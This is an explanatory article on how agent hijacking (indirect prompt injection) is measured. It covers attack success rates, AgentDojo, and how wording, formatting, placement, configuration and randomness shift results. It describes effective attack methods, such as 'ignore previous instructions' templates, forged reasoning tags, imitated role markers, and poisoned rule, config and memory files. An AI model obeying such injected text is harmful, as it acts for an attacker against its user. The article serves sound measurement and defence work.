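# Measuring how vulnerable AI agents are to attack when small changes in wording change the result

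## What an agent security test measures

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a command line. As it works, it reads a lot of text that its user didn't write, such as incoming mail, web pages and shared files. Anyone who can put text in one of those places can try to use it to steer the agent. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection or agent hijacking. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the second term.

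To find out how vulnerable an agent is, testers stage such attacks and count how many work. The result is usually one percentage, the attack success rate, which developers and researchers use to rank models and choose between defenses. This rate can change a lot when a tester rewords the attack, repeats the run, updates the model or allows more tries, so interpreting it requires knowing exactly what it is a percentage of.

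### Why text in a file can work as an instruction

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent runs. The agent starts with the developer's system message, which sets out its role and tools, followed by the user's request. The model then writes some reasoning, calls a tool and receives the result, and it repeats these steps until it has finished. Software joins the system message, the request and every tool result into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Special markers show where each part begins, but nothing in the model's architecture separates the parts. The model applies the same computation to the body of an email as to the user's request.

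Training can make a model more likely to prioritize the user's words, but it doesn't guarantee this, and it competes with the model's general tendency to follow instructions wherever they appear. CAISI treats this as a new case of an old computer security problem, in which trusted instructions and untrusted data arrive mixed together.

Jailbreaking is often confused with indirect prompt injection, but it is a different attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to produce content that its developer has prohibited, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the user is the victim and the attacker may never interact with the model directly. The difference matters for measurement because the success of a jailbreak normally depends on what the model writes, while the success of a hijacking depends on what the agent does. Some of the most careful statistical work on attack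 success rates concerns jailbreaks. Its lessons about repeated sampling and faulty judging apply fairly well to agents, but the success rates it reports do not.

### One scenario, from request to verdict

Suppose Maria asks her agent to find out when Saturday's pottery class starts and put it in her calendar. The agent can search her mail, open web pages and add calendar events. A stranger has left a comment on the pottery studio's page asking for an event called "Buy oranges" on Sunday. The event is harmless, but it is suitable for the test because Maria did not request it.

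The agent searches the mail, finds a link to the studio and opens the page. The page, including the comment, comes back as a tool result. The agent may then add the class and ignore the comment, add both events, add only "Buy oranges", or stop and ask Maria what she wants. When the run ends, a small program compares the calendar with its earlier state to check whether the class is there at the right time and whether "Buy oranges" is there on Sunday.

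The first check measures utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. The second measures whether the attack succeeds. A test needs both because one result doesn't determine the other. An agent that adds both events completes Maria's task but also carries out the stranger's, while an agent that does nothing resists every attack but completes no tasks.

Maria's request, the stranger's goal and the comment section make up one scenario. A more polite or more urgent note with the same request would be a second wording of the same attack. A run is one complete execution of the agent.

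### AgentDojo and its descendants

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a larger test of this form, and many later tests build on it. It has four simulated environments, each with its own data, tools, user tasks and injection tasks (the attacker's goals). Each scenario pairs a user task with an injection task from the same environment, and the test includes every such pair.

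| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (hotels, flights, restaurants) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

For each user task, the designers also recorded a correct sequence of tool calls, which lets them put the attacker's text where the agent will read it while doing the task. Otherwise, a low attack success rate might only mean that the agent never saw the attack.

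Programs evaluate each run by inspecting the agent's output and the state of the environment before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They report three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of scenarios in which the agent completes the user's task despite the injection and without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

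Even within AgentDojo, these definitions vary slightly. *SecOPD* (2026) counts user-task success under attack whether or not the attacker also succeeds, so one run can count as a success for both the user and the attacker. The set of scenarios has changed too. Version 1.2.1 has 949, and all of the increase is in Workspace, which went from 240 to 560. Some of the added goals, which involve mass data theft, came from *agentdojo inspect*, the US government's extended copy of AgentDojo. Two papers that report "the AgentDojo rate" may therefore be based on different tests.

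Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, also found faults in how AgentDojo is built. In some scenarios the injected text replaces information that the user's task requires, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could complete the task even if it resisted the attack. Some utility checks are too rigid. For example, one fails the agent if it sends an extra message along with the right one. Repairing the test raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from about 61% to 72% with no change to the agent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues still credit AgentDojo with getting the field started, and newer tests keep its basic structure. *AgentDyn* (2026), for instance, uses the same four components with more open-ended tasks.

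AgentDojo was designed as a framework to which others would add adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to how the system or its defense behaves. It was not meant to be a static test, in which the attack texts are fixed in advance without regard to the system under test. In practice, many papers ran its default attack, a generic message that another task must be done first, and reported the result.

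That default attack still has a use in 2026, though a narrower one. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it against five models without any added defense, on the 389 scenarios in Banking, Slack and Travel. The attack reached its goal in 58.6% of scenarios with GPT-4o-mini, 50.4% with Gemini-2.5-Flash, 22.6% with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 6.9% with GPT-5.4-mini and 0.3% (one scenario) with Claude Haiku 4.5.

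A high rate here is unequivocally bad, since any attacker can use an attack text that has been public for two years. A low rate is much harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues call it "cheaply earned" because Claude Haiku 4.5 already has a rate near zero on its own, so a low rate for a defense tested on that model can't be credited to the defense. A rate of zero also doesn't always mean that the model resisted the attack. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), the same model also scored zero under its default system prompt, but the run records showed that it often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The experimenters had to add an instruction to act without asking for clarification before they could measure much at all.

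### Per attempt or per scenario

The attack success rate per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. The attack success rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The two rates are equal in AgentDojo's standard procedure, which makes one attempt on each scenario, but they can differ when a tester makes several attempts per scenario.

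Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document of test results that accompanies the model, gives both the success rate per attempt and the rate per scenario. According to VentureBeat, professional testers attacked the model in 129 web environments, ten times in each, for a total of 1,290 attempts. If, hypothetically, 130 attempts had succeeded, the rate per attempt would be about 10%. The rate per scenario would also be about 10% if those successes had all come from 13 environments where every attempt worked. It would be 100% if they had been spread as evenly as possible, because every environment would then have had at least one success.

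The label on a figure does not always make clear whether it is the share of attacks that succeeded or the share of environments in which at least one did. Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% for browser use by Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. This is the share of attacks encountered by the model that succeeded, though it could easily be misread as the share of environments in which at least one of the 100 attempts succeeded, which could be far higher.

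### What the rate is an estimate of

A compact notation helps to keep these things apart. Let

p(s, w, v, c)

be the probability that a single run ends with the attacker's goal reached, for scenario s, wording w, model version v and configuration c. The configuration is everything set around the model: system prompt, reasoning mode, tools, safeguards and temperature. Temperature is a setting that governs how much chance enters into the choice of each token. At zero the model takes the likeliest one, and at higher values less likely ones get through more often. Because of such randomness p is a probability, and not simply a yes or a no.

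Nobody publishes p for every combination. A published rate averages over some of the four, takes the maximum over others and holds the rest fixed. Statisticians call the resulting quantity the estimand. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if their estimands are. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a comparison that a larger sample would not make valid.

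Take two scenarios and two wordings. The first wording succeeds with probability 0.8 in the first scenario and 0.2 in the second, and the other wording does the reverse. Averaged over everything, the rate is 0.5. An attacker who has to settle on one wording for both scenarios also gets 0.5. An attacker who can fit the wording to the scenario gets 0.8. In general

average over s of [max over w of p(s, w, v, c)] ≥ max over w of [average over s of p(s, w, v, c)]

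and the agent is identical on both sides.

Published work covers both kinds of attacker. Ma and colleagues score each injection across all the user requests that would lead an agent to read it, because someone who plants text in a hotel review cannot know whose agent will read it. Debenedetti and colleagues include a measure that counts a scenario as a success for the attacker if any of several attacks works, so the attacker scores at least as high as with the best single wording for that scenario.

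An average success rate depends on how many scenarios of each type the test includes. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much the user left unspecified. With GPT-4o-mini and the default attack, the attacker succeeded in 43.3% of scenarios where the user had specified everything, 63.9% where the agent had to look up details such as an amount, and 87.5% where the action itself depended on what the agent found. Only 24 of the 389 scenarios are of the last type. The overall average is 58.6%, but it would be about 65% if there were equal numbers of each type. An average also gives all harms the same weight. CAISI reports a mean of 57% over five attacker goals that range from sending an innocuous email to running a malicious script, and it is hard to say what decision that mean should inform.

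The conditions a test holds fixed can affect its result even more. One is where the attacker's text appears, and most tests use only one kind of place. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran 13 models at temperature zero on AgentDojo's tasks and put the same text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description. Averaged over the four environments, the attack success rate against Gemini-3-Flash was 8.8% with the text in the output and 74.6% with it in the description. Against GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. Someone who tested only tool outputs would wrongly expect Gemini-3-Flash to be the safer of the two against text in descriptions as well. Across all 13 models, moving the text changed which model was more vulnerable in 35 of the 78 possible pairs. Configuration can also change the result. VentureBeat reports that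 safeguards in a coding environment reduced the success rate of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%.

The judge stands outside p(s, w, v, c), because p concerns what happened and not what somebody recorded. If the true rate is a, a judge that catches a share T of real successes and wrongly counts a share F of failures will record, on average,

T × a + F × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge's mistakes lower the measured rate to 46% for one system and raise it to 60% for the other.

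Programmatic checks like AgentDojo's remove much of this error, but someone still has to decide what counts as a successful attack. *Render Before Reading* compares a strict rule, which requires the agent to complete the attacker's goal with the required details, with a relaxed rule that also counts failed attempts. If an agent tries to pay the attacker but gets the account number wrong, only the relaxed rule counts it as hijacked.

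## How rewording changes whether an attack works

Many published attack success rates come from a single wording of each attack, which is a problem if the success probability p(s, w, v, c) changes much with the wording w. On some recent models, a different wording has moved the rate from above 90% to below 5%, while in another test ten paraphrases made no difference. These results differ partly because testers reword different things. They may change the attacker's instruction, its format and surroundings, or the legitimate text that the agent also reads, such as the user's request and the system prompt.

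### Prompt sensitivity in ordinary benchmarks

Researchers first noticed this sensitivity to wording in ordinary benchmarks, which involve no attacks. As *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) recounts, Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and measured how much performance varied. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) paraphrased the instructions instead. They evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks, over 6.5 million test items in all, and found that a different paraphrase could change a model's rank as well as its score. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing just the separator between the examples in a prompt shifted accuracy by as much as 30 percentage points.

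Some of this sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and compared rigid scoring rules with a language model that judged the meaning of each answer. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 under the rigid rules and 0.005 under the judge. The rigid rules had marked correct answers wrong because the answers came in an unexpected form.

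Averages can stay stable even when results on single questions change. When human raters checked a sample of the answers, for 27% of questions at least one of the 12 templates changed the verdict. These changes matter to a security tester because each scenario is a separate opportunity for an attacker.

Agent tests that check actions rather than text, such as whether an event is in a calendar, should suffer less from this artifact.

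### Rewording the injected instruction

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei et al., 2025) compared four attack templates in AgentDojo's Banking environment, using GPT-4o. A template is a fixed text with a slot for the attacker's goal, which here was to have the user's personal data emailed out. Two of the templates tell the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, one presents the goal as a to-do item, and AgentDojo's default is disguised as an important message from the user. The default succeeded most often, and an attacker who could pick the most effective template for each task would have gained only another 2.5 percentage points.

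The default template can also address the user and the model by name. With neither name, the attack succeeded in 12.7% of scenarios. Guessing either name wrong lowered this to 11.1%. The correct user name raised it to 15.8%, the correct model name to 14.3%, and both together to 16.8%. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that correct names can make the attack substantially more effective, but the differences are too small to support that. Their main experiments on these tasks use 64 scenarios, pairing 16 user tasks with four data requests. On a test of that size, a difference of 1.6 points is one scenario, and the largest gain, 4.1 points, is two or three.

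The benchmark's designers had already run the same comparison in 2024 on GPT-4o, over all four environments and with AgentDojo's own attacker goals. Using both correct names raised the attack success rate only from 45.8% to 47.7%, while a wrong user name cut it to 23.2% and a wrong model name to 23.7%. Correct names helped a little in both comparisons, but a wrong guess eliminated about half of the attacker's successes in this one and an eighth in the other.

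Newer models can be far more sensitive to wording. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies attacks that hide text in a document to make an assistant save a false statement to its long-term memory, where it can influence later sessions. One experiment combined five wordings of the request with four structures, which varied in whether an end-of-document marker came before the request and whether a closing line came after it. The experiment tested each of the 20 combinations on 30 samples per model, without added defenses. The rates below are the share of attempts in which the assistant saved the statement, averaged over the four structures.

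| Wording of the request | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to save | 95.8% | 97.5% | 24.2% |
| Urgent command | 94.2% | 97.5% | 14.2% |
| Conversational request | 56.7% | 72.5% | 23.3% |
| Very short note | 4.2% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Indirect hint | 3.3% | 8.3% | 0.0% |

The structure hardly mattered. Averaged over the five wordings, changing it moved the rate by less than five points on any model.

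The collapse in the bottom two rows may not be due to wording alone, because a hint that the assistant might like to know something is arguably a weaker request, not a rewording of the same one. The top three rows are a cleaner comparison, and no ranking of those wordings holds for all three models. A conversational tone lowered the attacker's success rate by about 40 points on Kimi K2.6 and 25 on GPT-5.4, but had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, which was most resistant to the urgent command.

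Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, kept the required action and its target fixed in 20 scenarios and changed only the framing. Against GPT-4o-mini, a plain instruction succeeded in 25% of scenarios, one that claimed authority in 60%, and one that assigned the agent a new role in 75%. Rashidi reports no significant difference, but tested each framing only against the one that claimed authority. Comparing the least and most successful framings (5 of 20 against 15 of 20) gives a p-value of about 0.004 by Fisher's exact test, so framing very probably did matter, though 20 scenarios are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

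Phrases that seem likely to strengthen an attack can weaken it. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that writes no text but picks an action from a fixed list and reports a probability for each. Across 510 cases, the study kept everything except the attack wording identical to the byte. Adding an order to ignore previous instructions lowered the average probability of the attacker's action by 0.032, and the share of calls that selected it fell from 2.0% to zero. Adding a marker of importance and making the wording more conversational each lowered the probability by only 0.006. Jev is an unusual system and these attacks rarely worked on it, but the study's control over wording is the tightest in this literature.

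Sometimes wording makes no difference because every version of an attack succeeds. In one *LongPIBench* (2026) test of automated paper reviewing, all six attack templates succeeded every time. When a small DeepSeek chat model summarized emails, the same templates succeeded between 34% and 79% of the time, depending on the template.

### Changing the format and the place

An attacker can also keep the same request and change its style or formatting. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) tests malicious instructions written in the style of the agent's own reasoning. Against MiniMax-M2.5, these instructions succeeded in 42% and 50% of runs on two harmful tasks with the tags that normally mark a model's reasoning, and in 8% and 10% without them. Style mattered even more than the tags in this case, since a request for the same actions written like a user's message never succeeded.

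*ChatInject* (2025) reports that imitating the markers that separate system, user and assistant messages raised attack success on every model tested. The increase was small on Grok-2, whose own format has weak markers, and larger on models such as Qwen-3, whose markers are explicit. These formatting effects are much larger than the effect of structure in *Hidden in Memory*, possibly because the formatting changes who appears to be speaking.

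The software around the agent also changes the format, independently of the attacker. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on the same web pages in different formats. Models followed the injected instructions in 3.9% of runs when they saw plain text, 1.1% when they saw HTML and 0.2% when they saw the raw server response. Part of the drop comes from failed runs. About a fifth of HTML runs and a quarter of raw-response runs ended in errors, mostly because the page was too long for the model. These errors wouldn't explain the whole drop unless they occurred mainly in the most vulnerable models.

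An attack's position within a document can matter just as much. *Hidden in Memory* tested an attack on Kimi K2.6 at five positions, with a defense that labels documents as untrusted. For false statements about the user, the attack succeeded in 53% to 61% of attempts when placed inside the document, 6% at the very beginning, and 3% at the very end. Against GPT-5.5, it succeeded in 3% to 8% of attempts across all five positions.

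### When ten paraphrases made no difference

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in agents that review code on GitHub, a platform where programmers share and edit software. Outsiders propose changes through pull requests, and an attacker can put instructions in a pull request's written description, called its body. The attacker can also include a configuration file in the proposed change, and some review agents load such a file as if the project's owner had written it.

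In the researchers' main results, almost every attack succeeded in either all five runs or none, which was suspiciously consistent. To see whether small wording changes would break this pattern, they had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten paraphrases of each attack for each of the two places. One attack is meant to make the reviewer overlook a security flaw, and the other to make it reveal an access token. The researchers ran each paraphrase once against Anthropic's review workflow with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

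| Attack | Configuration file | Pull request body |
|---|---|---|
| Overlook a flaw | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Reveal a token | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The outcome here depended on the channel, and the wording had no visible effect. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is narrow, since it covers one workflow, one model and two attacks, with a single run per paraphrase. With 0 successes in 10 runs, the true success rate could still be well above zero. Because the paraphrases changed phrasing, order and surrounding text together, the test can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

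The channel also doesn't always determine whether an attack works. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.7 resisted both configuration-file attacks, while both attacks worked on GPT-4o-mini through either channel. On another platform, Hugging Face, the token attack worked through the pull request body in all five runs.

Wording also matters when an attack arrives through a channel the agent trusts. *"Your AI, My Shell"* (2025) placed attacks in rule files that Cursor, an AI coding editor, treats as project guidance. The standard framing presented the attacker's command as a mandatory debugging step, and 15 of 20 attacks succeeded. Without the debugging excuse, 17 succeeded, and 19 did when the text was moved elsewhere in the file. But none succeeded when the framing no longer called the step mandatory, and only one did with minimal context.

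The two results most likely differ because the studies tested different kinds of change. GitInject paraphrased whole attacks, whereas the coding-editor test removed parts of one. If so, attacks may still work fairly well when their vocabulary changes but depend heavily on a particular claim, such as that a step is required. None of these studies tested this directly.

### Rewording the legitimate text

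Changes to the user's request had little effect in the one experiment that isolated them. *"Your AI, My Shell"* tested five requests, some for an entirely different task, and 15 to 19 of the 20 attacks succeeded with each. With one run per attack, a difference of four attacks could easily be chance. The editor found and followed the infected rule file even when the request didn't mention it.

*Hidden in Memory* tested three models with system prompts and accompanying setups that imitate OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's products. The rates are the share of 100 samples in which the model saved the attacker's statement.

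| Model | GPT-style setup | Claude-style setup | Gemini-style setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

Comparing each model in its own company's setup would put GPT-5.5 at 97% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 36%. In the Claude-style setup, GPT-5.5 comes out far ahead. Much of what looks like a property of the model therefore comes from its configuration.

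The setups differ in more than wording. Each changes the system prompt, the memory tool, where old memories appear and how documents reach the model. The Claude-style prompt explicitly warns about malicious memories, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the Gemini-style setup protected GPT-5.5 equally well without such a warning. The effect of the tool descriptions is unknown because they changed along with everything else.

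Two versions of a safety instruction told the model not to save things just because a document asked it to. With the short version, placed at the end of the system prompt, an attack still succeeded in 86% of attempts on GPT-5.4 and 94% on Kimi K2.5. A longer version, refined by an automated search, lowered these rates to 1% and 38%. The longer version also describes typical attacks and gives a rule for telling the user's words from the document's, so the improvement comes from content as well as phrasing.

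### Why small changes can matter

The best-tested explanation for why rewording matters is that models have no firm separation between instructions and data, so they infer who wrote a passage partly from its style. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tests this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. One measures how strongly the model represents a passage as its own reasoning. Genuine reasoning scored 75% on average, ordinary user text scored close to zero, and forged reasoning inside a user's message scored 64%. When the experimenters rewrote the forged reasoning in a different style, its score fell to 12% and the attack failed. Across 626 attempts, the attack success rate rose almost steadily with the score.

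That is good evidence, though those 626 attempts were jailbreaks, and changing the style may change more than the apparent speaker. The account fits the results on MiniMax-M2.5, where imitated reasoning worked but the same request in a user's voice did not.

A different explanation is that developers train models to resist known attacks, so a stock phrase like an order to ignore previous instructions might now work as a warning sign. The results on Jev fit this, as does Claude Haiku 4.5's greater resistance to urgent commands. But this is still a conjecture, because none of these experiments varied the training, and Wu and Lim state that their comparison doesn't establish how Jev represents the phrase internally.

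A third possibility is that some decisions sit close to a tipping point. Suppose an agent has two options, and define the margin as

M = P(safe action) − P(attacker's action)

A rewording makes the attacker's action the more likely option if it shifts more than M/2 of probability to that action from the other option, where M is the margin between them. The shift must exceed 0.05 when the margin is 0.1, and 0.4 when the margin is 0.8.

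Wu and Lim looked for this pattern after letting an automated search adjust each attack. The attack succeeded in all 13 cases with an initial margin of 0.1 or less, compared with 5 of the other 497. They rightly call the analysis exploratory, since nine of the 18 successes had worked before the search began and 14 involved the same attacker goal. Work on ordinary tasks suggests the same pattern. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats the model as a mathematical function and uses a Taylor expansion to approximate how far a small change in the input moves the output. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models answer more consistently across prompts when they are more confident.

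The tipping-point idea would also explain why wording seems irrelevant in some tests. If a better wording adds 1 to the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), an attack that worked 50% of the time would work 73% of the time. An attack that worked 1% of the time would rise only to 2.7%, and one that worked 99% of the time would rise only to 99.6%. Running ten paraphrases once each would almost certainly not reveal the last two changes. A test in which everything succeeds or everything fails, like the one in GitInject, therefore provides little information about how rewording affects attacks in the middle range.

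### Building a fair set of paraphrases

A paraphrase set should keep the attacker's goal fixed, including the tool call and its details. Alizadeh and colleagues found that a request for the user's password alone failed on every model except Llama-4, while a request for less sensitive data succeeded in 93% of scenarios with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averaging these results as if the two goals were different wordings of the same request would exaggerate the effect of wording. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested models that write industrial compliance documents, found that the kind of attack appeared to matter more than the kind of document.

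The set should also vary one factor at a time. Linguists' categories can help separate the factors. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), for example, sorts paraphrases by the type of change, such as vocabulary, syntax or word form. For attacks, testers should also vary the apparent speaker, tone, stated reason, formatting and position separately. Where factors might interact, testers can try them in combination, as *Hidden in Memory* did with its five wordings and four structures. Wu and Lim tested their two markers separately and together, keeping the rest of the input unchanged.

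Researchers then have to check that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Wu and Lim checked that names, amounts and other details were intact in their conversational rewrites before using them. As a further control, researchers can give the agent each paraphrase as the user's own request. If the agent still doesn't carry out the action, the wording is unclear, and the paraphrase's failure as an attack is not evidence about the agent's security.

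Language models make it easy to produce paraphrases, but a model trained to avoid harm may refuse to rewrite an attack, or return a milder version without saying so, such as one that asks for permission or adds a warning. If a tester discards the refusals and keeps the rest, the attacks are gentler than intended and the agent looks safer than it is. Harmless goals such as the "Buy oranges" event avoid much of this problem, and people can write the versions that a model declines to produce. In GitInject, the 10 out of 10 result in the configuration file shows that the paraphrases Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for it were still strong enough to work. The 0 out of 10 result in the pull request body leaves open whether the paraphrases there were too weak.

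The tester should fix the set of wordings before seeing any results, since keeping only the ones that work turns the test into a search for the best attack. The report should give the success rate for each wording. The following figures are invented, and each is the share of attempts that succeed on the same scenarios, with many runs per wording.

| Wording | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 2% |
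| 2 | 32% | 5% |
| 3 | 30% | 8% |
| 4 | 31% | 45% |
| 5 | 29% | 90% |
| Mean | 30% | 30% |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 points | 33.8 points |

A tester who used only wording 1 would conclude that Agent B is much safer than Agent A, while one who used only wording 5 would conclude that it is much more dangerous. An attacker who knows the best wording succeeds 32% of the time against A and 90% of the time against B. The two agents have the same mean partly because of which wordings were included in the set. Without wording 5, A's mean stays at about 30% and B's drops to 15%.

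## Why identical tests give different results

A tester can run the same test twice, with the scenario, wording, model version and configuration fixed, and see the attack succeed once and fail once. Both runs have the same probability of success, p(s, w, v, c), but their outcomes can differ by chance. This randomness comes from how the software picks each token, how the server rounds numbers and how the environment responds, and an agent's many steps can amplify it. The judge can also make errors when scoring the runs.

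### Sampling at a given temperature

For each new token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. With scores z and temperature τ,

P(token i) = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

Suppose Maria's agent has just read the stranger's note, and only two continuations are plausible. The attacker's continuation begins a calendar entry for "Buy oranges", and the safe one carries on with the pottery class. If the safe continuation scores one point higher, the agent follows the attacker's instruction 27% of the time at temperature 1, 12% at 0.5, and never at 0, where the software always takes the top token. If the attacker's continuation scores one point higher, the same temperatures give 73%, 88% and 100%. Lowering the temperature makes the higher-scoring option more likely, so it makes the agent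 safer only when that option is the safe one.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. Fixing the seed can make sampling repeatable, but only if the program also uses the numbers in the same order. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) tests attacks on agents that operate a computer through screenshots. It reports slightly different success rates from two evaluation scripts with the same seed, because the scripts drew random numbers in a different order.

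Testers cannot set the seed or the temperature on many commercial models. Paeng (2026) notes in *The Injection Paradox* that Anthropic's programming interface offers no sampling seed. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any temperature other than the default. An error message posted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that GPT-5 mini also accepts only its default temperature of 1.

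### Why temperature 0 still varies

Even where temperature 0 is available, it doesn't guarantee identical outputs. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each at temperature 0. The responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The underlying cause is rounding. Running a language model involves billions of additions. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

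Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the changing order mainly to the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the server divides up its sums. An agent's output can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same model at that moment. A more common explanation is that a graphics processor does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. The paper shows that this is mostly wrong for language models, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor gives exactly the same result each time.

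*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different completions. With the order of additions made independent of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical, but the processing time rose from 26 to 42 seconds. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an approach with less overhead, LLM-42, which enforces identical results only for the requests that need them.

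Rounding differences are tiny, so at temperature 0 they change the output only where the top two tokens are almost tied. Consistent with this, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found that differences were rare and clustered at a few token positions across thousands of completions from OpenAI's interface with fixed seeds. It also lists causes other than batch size, such as reuse of cached calculations and routing in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), using four processors instead of two generally increased the variation, and storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 removed most of it.

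Rounding can also affect results above temperature 0, because it slightly shifts the probabilities from which the software samples (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026). *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes between fixing the seed, which addresses variation from sampling, and using calculations that don't depend on the batch, which addresses variation from rounding. Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware can do both.

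Perfect repeatability helps testers find out why a particular run went wrong, but it doesn't make the attack success rate more accurate. A fully deterministic test gives the same outcome every time a tester repeats a scenario. If the real agent would fall for the attack 40% of the time, the test will still measure a success rate of either 0% or 100% for that scenario.

### How small differences grow over an agent's steps

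Slight changes in the wording of a chatbot's answer usually don't change its meaning. Such changes affect an agent more, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for everything that follows, and a different tool call returns different information.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the same programming task at temperature 0. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, but at the 94th, one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then looked inside a single file, inserted its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

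This example comes from the largest study of the problem, which covers 60,000 trajectories (complete records of runs). Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on 500 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The study measured coding success, so its figures show how much agents vary but not how much attack success rates vary.

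The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. At temperature 0, the standard deviations ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points, and three of the six exceeded 1.5. Setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the variation between runs, but it delayed the first difference. With the model DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0.

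Results on single tasks can change a lot between runs even when the overall score has a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. In its better scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average. Over five attempts, it solved about 16% of tasks every time, 47% never, and the other 37% only in some runs. The overall score changes little because most of these differences cancel out across 500 tasks. With the same mix of tasks, a test of 50 would have a standard deviation of nearly 5 points.

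In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), differences between runs also mostly cancelled out in the total. Its agents tried to reproduce 100 known security flaws in the Linux operating system. Under identical settings, they reproduced 56 flaws in one run and 52 in another, but 11 were reproduced only in the first run and 7 only in the second. A single run would more often mislead a security tester who wants to know which scenarios are dangerous than one who wants only the average.

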